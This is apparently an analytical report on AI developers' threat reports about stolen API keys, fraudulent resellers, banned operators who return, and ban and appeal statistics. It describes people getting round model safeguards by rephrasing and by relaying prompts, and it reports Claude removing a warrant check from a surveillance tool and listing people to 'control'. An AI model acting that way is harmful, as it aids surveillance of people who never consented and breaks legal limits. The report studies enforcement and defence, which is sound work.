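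The activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, and about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform that included people's political opinions. The activist combined some of this with data from older leaks and published a search service on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. The campaign didn't use an account in the activist's name, so closing such an account could not have prevented any of this.

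The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in GTG-50014 looked for credentials on a much larger scale. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The group also stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe an identity company, continue an attack on a nonprofit, and develop a shop for stolen payment cards.

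Three weeks was a long time for this group, which in another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a developer or owner who noticed a stolen key within a day, which is quick by most standards, could still have been too late to protect the next victim.

A company may also search its own systems thoroughly and find no break-in, because its key was stolen from a supplier. Anthropic found that the affiliates had taken a target's AI keys from its software suppliers. A company in that position would have to rely on a warning from the supplier or on unusual activity on the key to learn of the theft.

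GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked hotel booking and payment companies before turning to the AI industry. The operator tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its credentials, including keys for several developers' models. The attack software immediately and automatically switched from the operator's own keys to the stolen ones. It continued attacking both the company and unrelated targets, so the company was unknowingly supplying the computing for an attack on itself.

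After a switch like this, banning the operator's original account would no longer stop the work. The switch could still leave a trace if the same task stopped on one account and continued on another. A developer with a behavioural signature for the operator might recognise this pattern, but only if both accounts used its models.

The operator then used the same infrastructure to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Stolen keys let the operator act as an existing customer, but customers couldn't use the unreleased model.

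### A false reseller and the market for stolen access

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave customers also stole their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

In a similar scheme that Anthropic describes, the malware stayed on the victim's computer and kept checking for new sessions. If the developer or the victim reset a stolen credential, the malware could send the thief the new one as soon as the victim logged in again. Revoking the credential is therefore only a temporary fix unless the victim also removes the malware. Victims who were looking for an unauthorised discount may be reluctant to tell the developer what happened.

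Anthropic reports that several criminal groups now aim solely to obtain AI access. They often sell stolen keys and sessions through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who use each one until its allowance runs out and then replace it. The person who misuses a key may therefore have no connection with the person who stole it, and catching one does not stop the other.

SecurityBrief US, citing Google's September 2026 findings, reported that prices for stolen AI accounts have risen. Higher prices give thieves more reason to steal keys.

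### How long access lasted and who could notice

| Case | Reported length of access | Who was in a position to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | At least July to September 2024, over many keys | Microsoft, from prohibited images; customers, from their usage |
| GTG-50029 | A month, over several keys | Anthropic, from the hacking; owners, from small rises in usage |
| GTG-50014 | About three weeks on one key | Anthropic, from the hacking; the owner, from its usage; the supplier, if it detected the theft |
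| GTG-50020 | Not stated | The AI company whose keys the operator took; the developers of the models |
| GTG-50021 | Not stated | Customers, if they noticed the wrong model or the malicious software; Anthropic, from unfamiliar logins |

The three weeks in GTG-50014 refer to one key, while the month in GTG-50029 is the length of a campaign in which individual keys may have lasted only days. The figures leave out thefts that nobody noticed or that ended too quickly to interest an investigator.

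Anthropic doesn't say who first noticed the theft in its cases, or whether any of the owners complained. Microsoft noticed the Azure thefts itself, which was easier because the images were prohibited no matter who made them. Hacking is harder to judge because some customers do it legitimately. A thief who used a key for translation or homework might give the developer no reason to investigate.

When Microsoft confirms abuse on its Azure service, it emails the customer and usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem before it suspends access, unless the abuse is severe or repeated. A customer whose key was stolen might first learn of the theft from this email. However, some approved customers with sensitive data can turn off abuse monitoring, and Microsoft then stores none of their prompts. If somebody steals one of their keys, detection depends much more on the customer.

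Owners can limit the damage even when nobody notices the theft by replacing their keys regularly, as Microsoft advises. If an owner replaces a key every 30 days and a thief steals it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 15 days on average. Weekly replacement cuts the average to three and a half days, and would have ended the three weeks of access in GTG-50014 after seven days at most. But this works only if the thief can't get a new key, and some of the GTG-50014 hackers created fresh credentials inside their victims' accounts to keep their access after the stolen ones were replaced.

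## What happened after the bans: operations that stopped, continued or returned

Most threat reports end with the ban. Apart from Alibaba's switch to a second pool of accounts, the table lists 13 cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic gave some indication of what happened next. In five, an operator returned to a developer's service or tried to. The developer did not establish in any of the 13 cases that the operator had given up for good.

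| Operator | Date of ban | What followed | Time elapsed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform for life-science researchers | May 2026 | Returned to Claude, soon under new identities | Days | Anthropic saw the later activity |
| "Stop News" (Russia) | October 2024 | Returned to ChatGPT | A year at most | New content on sites posing as the same news outlets |
| STORM-2035 (probably Iran) | August 2024 | Returned to ChatGPT | Ten months at most | OpenAI recognised the operation but did not explain how |
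| "High Five" (Philippines) | Spring 2025 | Tried several times to return to ChatGPT | About three months at most | Technical and behavioural indicators |
| Kenyan political campaign (GTG-54004) | Not published | An operator returned to OpenAI's service; Anthropic found a campaign on Claude | Not published | A tip from OpenAI |
| "A2Z" | 2024 | OpenAI linked the operator to a campaign on Claude | Months | Anthropic's report on that campaign |
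| "Nine-emdash Line" (China) | 2025 | X accounts kept posting | Not published | Philstar, a Philippine news site, found some of them |
| Consultant in Mali (GTG-50027) | January to July 2026 | Surveillance platform kept running | No interruption | The platform used local models |
| Weapons group in Yemen (GTG-87001) | December 2025 to August 2026 | Group still had offline tools | No interruption | Anthropic had evidence of the tools |
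| French advertising agency (GTG-54002) | December 2025 to August 2026 | No return reported | Unknown | No later activity described |
| Surveillance vendor (GTG-54009) | June 2026 | No return reported | Three months to the report | No later activity described |
| "Sneer Review" (China) | Spring 2025 | No return reported | Unknown | No later activity described |
| ScopeCreep malware developer | Spring 2025 | Code host removed the malware; no return reported | Unknown | OpenAI worked with the host |

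The times for Stop News and STORM-2035 run from each operator's first ban to the report of its return, so both may have come back much sooner.

### Operators who came back

In May 2026, one of Claude's safety classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a virus. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to language models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised their location and used a zero-data-retention service, which doesn't store customers' prompts or the model's answers. Its developers also used their own Claude accounts, some of them from resellers, to build the platform.

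Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays that hid the users' location, and notified government authorities and other affected AI developers. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through partner companies that keep no data. The ban seems to have delayed the operator by a few days and required some new subscriptions, and it may not have affected the researchers.

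After returning, the platform's developers changed it to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude's safeguards therefore did more than the ban to keep the most sensitive requests off Anthropic's service, although the researchers could still try them elsewhere. The virus research continued, and the safeguards did not stop Claude from helping to edit documents about it that emphasised the functions the altered virus would lose.

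The Russian campaign Stop News also came back. OpenAI disrupted it in October 2024, and a year later Nimmo and colleagues reported new ChatGPT accounts being used to write for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets. The operators made far fewer images than before and more text, including scripts for short news videos, which they apparently produced with other companies' tools. VIGINUM, the French agency, had also noticed a steep fall in the campaign's use of AI images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings.

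A TikTok account linked to Stop News had an AI-generated newsreader in January 2025, about three months after the disruption. The campaign was therefore using AI by then, possibly from another company, but it is unclear when it returned to ChatGPT.

The first accounts of STORM-2035, an operation with probable links to Iran, were banned in August 2024. In June 2025, Nimmo and colleagues described new accounts whose users wrote in Persian and asked for about a dozen tweets at a time, written as if by people in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. One tweet refers to the "Liberation Day" tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025, so the operation was active more than seven months after the ban.

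STORM-2035 originally wrote for X, Instagram and a set of websites. After it returned, OpenAI found the operation's comments only on X and thought the operators were trying harder to keep different lines of work apart. If so, OpenAI may have missed other lines of work.

Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, ran "High Five", an operation that posted large numbers of comments praising President Marcos on TikTok and Facebook. After OpenAI banned the first accounts, the company apparently tried several times to return. Nimmo and colleagues don't say whether any attempt succeeded, or for how long.

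In the Kenyan case, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's service. Anthropic then found a Claude account writing tweets in batches of exactly 50, which praised the energy minister and predicted the break-up of the opposition. Anthropic's description does not make clear whether the same person ran the accounts on both services. If so, that person had returned to OpenAI's service while also using Claude.

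Four of these five operators apparently had clients. The life-science platform served researchers, the Kenyan operator also promoted retail brands, and marketing companies seem to have run Stop News and High Five. A business that has promised work to a client has a strong reason to replace a lost account, but businesses may also be easier to recognise when they return because they keep working for the same clients and brands. Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

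### Cases that may or may not be returns

OpenAI disrupted suspected North Korean job fraud in early 2025 and had found more of it by June. Nimmo and colleagues write that "these actors" had previously invented job applicants by hand and were now trying to automate their résumés, which suggests that the same people returned within a few months. But the report covers several suspected schemes, doesn't identify the people behind them, and doesn't label the case as a return, so the new accounts could have belonged to another team doing the same kind of work.

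OpenAI wrote about Spamouflage's use of its models in May 2024. The Chinese law enforcement official who kept a diary in ChatGPT later described teams that had created one of the campaign's websites. The official may never have lost an account before, even if colleagues had. Whether this counts as a return depends on whether the operator is defined as the official, the official's unit or the whole campaign.

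Scam centres probably account for many returns that never become separate case studies. According to Nimmo and colleagues, they very often try to start again after disruption, with some changes in behaviour. OpenAI published no count of these attempts.

### Operations that no longer needed the account

Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but it acknowledges that the ban disrupted only the consultant's design work and not the finished platform, which runs on local models. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and it can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part that writes the dossiers. The intelligence service may find the software harder to repair or extend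 without Claude, but it can keep using it. An earlier ban might have left the service with an unfinished product.

The weapons group in northern Yemen was at an earlier stage. It used Claude in place of human software engineers for rocket and missile projects, and it test-fired one rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

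By the time of the ban, however, the group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. It could still test its designs on a computer, but unless it found another model or opened new accounts, it had lost the assistant it consulted when a real test went wrong. Anthropic writes that in its weapons cases, banning every account it could link to an operator shut down the whole operation. In the Yemen case, that can only be true of the part that depended on Claude.

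Other operators kept what they had already made. The Iranian unit in Qom had released its browser extension, and closing a Claude account does not uninstall it. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator had a script for scheduling YouTube videos a month or more ahead, so queued videos could keep appearing after the ban unless YouTube removed them. Anthropic shared its findings with the video platforms.

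Russian state media had little need of Claude to keep broadcasting. The four accounts that Anthropic closed belonged to people who used the model as a sub-editor in newsrooms that already had staff, sources and audiences. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. The newsrooms may have become slower or less productive in some languages after the bans, but outsiders could not easily measure this.

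"Nine-emdash Line", the Chinese operation that posted about the South China Sea and Philippine politics, kept posting from its X accounts after losing its ChatGPT accounts. Nimmo and colleagues learned this partly from Philstar, which had found some of the X accounts independently. The operators may have written the later posts themselves, used another model or reused old material.

### Whether bans kept operations from finding an audience

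Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network of fake news sites early, before it could build a real audience. The network had already had at least four months to attract readers, though, since most of its commenting accounts on X dated from June and July 2025 and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards. It published thousands of articles, most of which drew little visible response.

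Nimmo and colleagues thought "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation that attacked a Taiwanese video game and a Pakistani activist, was in its infancy when they disrupted it. Its two Facebook pages had no followers, but two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them. Much of the apparent interest was fake. The network had written 220 comments for one video, which showed 199 comments in total. The operation might have grown if OpenAI had not disrupted it, but these figures give little reason to expect that.

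Most operations that survived a ban also drew little engagement. After STORM-2035 returned, its typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes. The main X account for Stop News had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos did better, and one reached 63,300 views, but Nimmo and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had shared them widely.

The Chinese official's reports describe an operation with far more staff and similar results. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, according to OpenAI. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. A campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi lost almost 200 social media accounts in its first few days, by the official's count. The campaign continued into November with a corrected version of its Japanese hashtag, but none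 of the videos OpenAI found on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views.

These cases suggest that many influence operations fail because of their own weaknesses, so closing an account doesn't prove that the developer kept the audience small. The comparison is imperfect, since an operation that survived a ban may still have lost time, staff or followers as a result. Developers may also be better at catching clumsy operations than skilful ones.

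An operation's reach seems to depend more on how it distributes its material than on who or what wrote it. Of the six Rybar tweets that OpenAI traced from ChatGPT to X, the most-viewed had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Banning the ChatGPT account stops it from supplying text, but both X accounts keep their followers. Anthropic likewise found that operations reached the widest real audiences when state radio and television carried their material. The influence operations with the greatest reach are therefore probably among those that lose least from an AI ban.

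Surveillance and malware don't need an audience, so an early ban can matter more. Anthropic closed the account linked to the surveillance vendor S2T during a pilot project and found no evidence that the later stages had been used against real people. But S2T was advertising a surveillance product by 2023, well before the project, and could presumably continue the work by other means.

In the ScopeCreep case, removing the malware from the code-hosting site protected people who might have downloaded it, whatever its developer did next. The ban probably had less effect, because the developer already discarded each ChatGPT account after one conversation and opening another would have been routine.

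### Moves to other models

The A2Z case is the clearest link between an operator banned by one developer and activity on another's service. Nimmo and colleagues call it a striking example of hopping between models. If the operator turned to Claude because of OpenAI's ban, this was displacement, but the operator may have been using both services all along.

Many operators use several models at once. The Russian account behind the "No Bell" articles on African politics asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini. Chinese-speaking users who wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. A Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report connected targeting software to a model on an internal network while still using Claude. Operators like these can respond to a ban by giving more of the work to another model they already use.

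The best-documented case of work continuing elsewhere followed a refusal, not a ban. In mid-October 2025, the Chinese official asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and the model refused. The official returned at the end of the month and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on a campaign with nearly the same structure. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. In another report, the official wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models that they could run on their own machines. It is unclear whether the staff used either model to plan this campaign or planned it themselves.

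The refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. If a unit with hundreds of staff can replace a model's help that quickly, banning one official's account is unlikely to stop its work.

Yet free local models haven't drawn all such users away from American services. OpenAI could not determine why the probable Chinese operators behind "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" preferred ChatGPT. They may have found its English more natural, which would matter to people posing as Americans. An operator forced onto a model they consider worse is at some disadvantage, even if the operation continues.

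Anthropic reports that a researcher used Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5, both from the company's weakest class of models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and substantially less than a stronger model could have given. The safeguards didn't stop the researcher, but they appear to have limited what the researcher gained. Zhipu's employees had a better alternative. After failing to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, they switched to another American developer's best model.

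### What developers do to prevent returns

After a ban, developers try to recognise the operator's next account. Anthropic built detections from behavioural signatures after closing the accounts behind the Kenyan, Bangladeshi, French and UAE-linked campaigns, among others. After banning the Moscow procurement manager, it also added monitoring for attempts to open new accounts.

The returns of Stop News, STORM-2035 and High Five show that a developer can recognise some banned operators, but not how many it misses or how many innocent users could be mistaken for one. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to try again, but did not report whether its new detections had caught anyone.

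A signature works for longer if the operator can't easily change the behaviour it relies on. The Bangladeshi operator could switch from batches of 15 headlines to batches of 12 by editing one line of a script. Some scammers stopped using em-dashes, and Stop News cut back on images. But Stop News could not have hidden where it published its articles without abandoning its established websites. Matching text to a known website is slow, though, because an investigator has to wait for the operator to publish it.

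Banning a whole organisation closes the accounts of colleagues who might otherwise carry on the work. Anthropic did this to the French agency and the two Iranian surveillance units. Such a ban should be most disruptive to a real company that also uses Claude for legitimate work, and much less so to an operator who can create organisations at will, like the Iranian malware developer who had 16 organisations with one user each. Banning every account linked to the life-science platform kept its operator out for only a few days.

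Anthropic's identity checks on suspicious users make a new account harder to get, but determined operators have ways around such checks. The Iranian propagandists verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked AI companies, tricked other people into completing identity checks on financial sites and then took over the verified sessions. The operator of the life-science platform returned under new identities, though it is unclear whether those accounts had to pass a check. Anthropic has not said how many suspicious users fail its checks, or how many who pass are later found to be banned operators.

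The best-documented successes came from companies sharing findings. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign, and Anthropic's public report helped OpenAI recognise the operator of A2Z. Meta gave OpenAI the lead for "Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation that wrote on both sides of American political disputes. Meta had first reported on that operator in 2022, according to Nimmo and colleagues, so the operator was still active about three years later. Operators found this way can still move to another service.

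None of these measures addresses the lack of records in the life-science platform's case. Its customers reached Claude through partners that kept no data, so investigators had little to examine afterwards. Without stored data, a classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators can't compare requests over time to find a behavioural signature. Anthropic concludes that developers should offer their most capable biology models only to approved users, verify those users and their institutions, and keep enough data to notice misuse. Keeping data would also burden honest customers, since companies with confidential information have good reasons to prefer services that store nothing.

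### Ban at once or watch first

A developer that discovers an operator can close the account immediately or leave it open to learn more. The main argument for waiting is that the developer can't watch an operator it has banned. If OpenAI had banned the Chinese official as soon as ChatGPT refused to plan the Takaichi campaign, it would not have seen the progress report two weeks later. That report showed that the campaign had gone ahead, which hashtag it was using and how many accounts it had lost. OpenAI doesn't say that it left the account open on purpose, and it may not yet have noticed the official.

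While an account stays open, the developer can also learn about people and equipment outside its service. While investigating Sneer Review, OpenAI saw the users write a performance review describing how they had set up the operation. The suspected North Korean job fraudsters used ChatGPT at so many stages of their work that OpenAI could warn different companies and authorities about each stage. Nimmo and colleagues observe that using AI made these operators more efficient but also more exposed.

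An AI developer may also learn how operators react to other companies' bans. After WhatsApp closed groups belonging to a Cambodian investment scam, OpenAI saw the scammers generate messages for their victims that blamed the closures on false reports by a competitor.

The objection to watching is that people may get hurt in the meantime. The Date Bait romance scammers' own records suggest that they took in thousands of dollars a day. If they took in $3,000 a day, victims would lose $30,000 during ten days of watching. Intrusions can do harm even faster. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over one company's cloud systems in about three hours.

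Some harm also can't be reversed. A Chinese operator used Claude to translate messages in real time while trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Closing the account doesn't undo the harm to a person who has already been drawn into spying or identified to Chinese security services. The people at risk have not agreed to take part in an investigation. And once a developer knows what an operator is doing, continuing to provide the service means knowingly helping the operator.

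Whether to ban an operator now or watch them first also depends on how long a ban would keep them out. Suppose an operator does the same amount of harm every day they have access. Over 100 days, if the developer bans them now and they return for good after five days, they are active for 95 days. If the developer watches for ten days and learns enough to keep them out for the next 30, they are active for 70. But if an immediate ban would have kept them out permanently, watching only adds ten days of harm. These numbers are invented, and a developer seldom knows beforehand which situation it is in.

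A developer can also ban an operator's accounts first and learn more if the operator returns. Anthropic closed the life-science platform's accounts in May. When the operator came back, Anthropic used what it saw to better understand the earlier findings. This approach avoids knowingly leaving the original accounts open, but it works only if the developer recognises the new ones. An operator who has just lost an account may also be more careful.

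Another compromise is to leave the account open but refuse the harmful requests. This worked fairly well with the Takaichi plan, since ChatGPT gave no advice and OpenAI still learned what happened. But refusals are not always reliable enough for this, and a developer that leaves an account open to learn more can end up helping with the harm. According to Anthropic, Claude at first refused the Chinese police academic's request for a "stability maintenance" report, but it produced the list of ten people to "control" after the academic rephrased the request.

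## Enforcement totals and the missing return rate

Very few of the bans that AI developers impose involve operations whose fate is known. Every six months, Anthropic publishes its total number of bans, appeals and reversed bans in its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI don't appear to publish an equivalent ban total for their AI services.

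| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

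Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold, from about 7,900 a day to 63,000. Appeals rose nearly as fast and stayed near 3.5% of bans. The number of successful appeals rose 25-fold, and their share of all appeals rose from about 3% to 11%. Earlier, bans had fallen by 37% in the first half of 2025 and then doubled.

Anthropic doesn't define the unit in its ban total, so readers can't tell whether closing an organisation with 60 members counts as one ban or 60. The total also counts accounts instead of people, so a single reseller that loses and replaces 100 accounts a day would add about 18,000 bans in six months.

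### Why bans rose eightfold

Anthropic has not explained the rise. Resellers and account farms may have registered far more accounts. Anthropic may also have enforced its region rule more strictly, improved its detection or gained more users. The totals can't fully separate these causes, but they make some versions of them unlikely.

The account pools in Anthropic's distillation cases make up a small share of its bans. The roughly 24,000 accounts it reported in February 2026 and the almost 25,000 it linked to Alibaba in June add up to less than 0.5% of its bans in that half-year, even if it banned all of them in that period. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, which summarises OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation.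 Even 50,000 a week would come to 1.3 million in six months, or 13% of the increase in Anthropic's bans.

However, distillation is only one reason to register accounts in bulk. A developer may close many fake accounts soon after sign-up, before anyone has used them, and those accounts would never appear in a case study.

Appeals rose to 398,000, which is evidence that fake accounts don't explain the whole increase in bans. Few people would appeal a ban on an account that a script can replace, so if all 9.95 million additional bans had fallen on such accounts, appeals should have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5% of bans.

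A mixture of fake and real users would fit the figures, though. If half of the additional accounts drew no appeals, the appeal rate for the other half would be about 7%, not far above the overall 5% in the first half of 2025. Resellers could also automate their appeals.

Stricter enforcement of the region rule would produce many appeals, since it affects ordinary users with conversations and subscriptions to lose. In its figures for the first half of 2025, Anthropic mentioned only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban, but in the next set it added its terms of service and its supported-region policy. If it began to count region bans only then, that could explain part of the doubling in late 2025. Such a change in counting can't explain the eightfold rise that followed, because the grounds did not change again, but Anthropic may still have enforced the same rule more strictly.

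Anthropic's September 2025 rule against companies with majority owners in unsupported regions probably accounts for only a small part of the increase. According to International Business Times' *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*, Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers at the time. Even if it had banned all of them, each would have needed over 30 accounts to produce the increase. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience at international firms in China, expected the rule's immediate commercial effect to be modest. Individuals who reach Claude through VPNs could be a much larger group, but Anthropic doesn't publish how many of them it bans.

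Identity checks probably explain little of the rise. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, an unofficial copy of an Anthropic help page, indicates that the company was introducing the checks for "a few use cases" in mid-April 2026, when only 11 weeks of the half-year remained.

Better detection is the hardest cause to test. If a developer doubles the share of misuse it catches, its bans rise by as much as if misuse had doubled. A breakdown by detection method would help. Anthropic doesn't provide one for its bans, but it does for its reports of child sexual abuse material. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 2,018 came from a classifier that recognises images missing from databases of known material.

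Outsiders also can't calculate bans per user. Anthropic discloses only that it averaged well below 45 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to October 2025. Stricter EU rules apply at 45 million. Bans don't always grow as fast as customer numbers. International Business Times reports that the number of accounts on course to bring in over $100,000 a year grew almost sevenfold in the year to September 2025. Bans in the second half of that year were only about a third higher than a year earlier. This comparison is loose because large companies probably account for few of Anthropic's bans.

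The age of each account at the time of its ban would be especially useful. Mass registration would be the obvious explanation if most of the 11.4 million accounts were less than an hour old, but a change in enforcement or detection would be more likely if most had been used normally for months.

### How many bans are wrongful

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, equal to 0.37% of the number it imposed, up from 0.12% in the previous half-year. If its reviewers were right to reverse them, the share of wrongful bans is probably at least 0.37%. At the other extreme, if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have closed about 1.2 million accounts by mistake.

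That second figure is almost certainly too high, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But some innocent users will open another account or go to a competitor instead of appealing, and reviewers will reject some valid appeals.

For every 10,000 bans Anthropic issued in early 2026, there were about 350 appeals and 37 reversals. These published figures would be the same whether Anthropic had made 50 mistakes and corrected three-quarters of them or made 500 and corrected 7%.

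The rise in successful appeals from 3% to 11% is also hard to interpret. A larger share of Anthropic's bans may have been mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A change in the kinds of bans could also raise the rate, because a traveller who signed up in an unsupported country may be able to show that they live elsewhere, while a scammer has little defence. Delays could distort the figures too, since Anthropic has warned of slow replies to appeals and may have decided some in a later half-year than it received them.

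Other online services reverse a larger share of the decisions that users appeal. The European Commission reports that platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. Most of these platforms do very different work from Anthropic, and the decisions include hiding or deleting a single post as well as suspending an account. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or corrects fewer of them.

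One mistake became public in April 2026, when Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a Latin American company that offers money transfers and prepaid cards. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the suspension notice, which said that automated systems had detected many signs of violations and that Anthropic's team had reviewed them. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained on X that Belo did not know which policy it had broken. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours later and apologised.

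If the notice was accurate, human review did not catch the error. Belo also had the advantage of publicity, which most banned users lack. Molina's complaint had spread widely by the time Anthropic restored the accounts. Molina had also threatened to move the company's software development to OpenAI's Codex. A wrongful ban can therefore push honest customers to another model, as a justified ban can do with scammers.

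To measure wrongful bans properly, a developer would have to recheck a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. According to the European Commission, EU law requires transparency reports to include a related measure, the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, with the figures in separate templates. It covers moderation only on the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, and Anthropic notes that the official format doesn't always suit such a service. Readers could not use an error rate for those features to work out how many of the company's worldwide bans were mistakes.

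### The few cases that developers study closely

OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues gave a total of over 40 networks, an average of about two a month. Tom's Hardware still repeated "more than 40" in August 2026, although OpenAI had published further cases by then.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. The earlier total of over 40 networks also included scams, hacking and surveillance, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show how many cases OpenAI added. Without the number of accounts involved, readers can't work out what share of OpenAI's bans came from these investigations.

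Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned about 1,700 times as many accounts, for all reasons, in the second half of 2025 alone.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the 832 as a subset with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so they are not a random sample of banned hackers. An account banned after a single suspicious request would probably not qualify. The study therefore probably overrepresents people who did a lot with Claude before Anthropic stopped them.

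Guru and colleagues summarised the activity on each account and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user seemed to pose, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

The score is the sum of these parts rather than their product, so that an account with working malware but no known victim does not score zero. It is meant to rank cases by how much attention defenders should give them, not to predict whether an attack will succeed.

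Two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, and these had above-average risk scores. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this increase. The increase also doesn't show that more hackers were using Claude.

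The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to risk. The median account used 16. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that attacked about 30 organisations, used 30 and received the maximum score of 100. Several low-risk users had more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of an attack with little human direction.

The study treats each account as one "actor", which is its main limitation for studying how often banned users return. A hacker with 29 accounts could appear as 29 actors, and one who came back after a ban could appear twice. The data might contain a year of returns, but Guru and colleagues don't report how many accounts shared an operator.

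Google and Microsoft publish even less information for judging their cases against overall enforcement. Google's threat reports describe disabled accounts and projects but give no total for Gemini. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers search engines and platforms with very large audiences in the EU, not state-linked or criminal operators as a group. Microsoft's most precise figure, the 379 compromised keys in the Storm-2139 case, counts stolen credentials rather than banned users.

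### Why the cases can't supply a return rate

None of the four companies appears to publish the share of banned operators who return, although OpenAI does distinguish some returning operators from new ones. Its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) labels the Russian campaign "recidivist."

Among the 13 operators for whom OpenAI or Anthropic gave some indication of what followed, five returned or tried to. That is 38%, but it would be a mistake to apply it to banned operators in general. A return may itself be the reason that a developer publishes a case, and developers miss some returns. A better estimate needs three quantities:

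return rate = observed returns ÷ (banned operators × chance that the developer notices a return)

Suppose a developer bans 40 operators and sees four return. If it notices every return, the return rate is 10%. If it notices half of them, about eight operators have returned and the rate is 20%. If it notices a fifth, the rate is 50%, and if it notices a tenth, all 40 have returned. The same four sightings are therefore compatible with most operators giving up or with all of them returning.

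The formula also depends on all four sightings being correct. If one was a newcomer with similar habits, only three were returning operators, and the estimate that assumes half of returns are noticed falls from 20% to 15%.

The return rate also depends on how long operators have had to come back. Suppose the developer banned 20 of the 40 operators last week and the other 20 a year ago, and all four returns came from the earlier group. Even if the developer notices every return, the overall rate of 10% is misleading, because 20% of the operators banned a year ago have returned.

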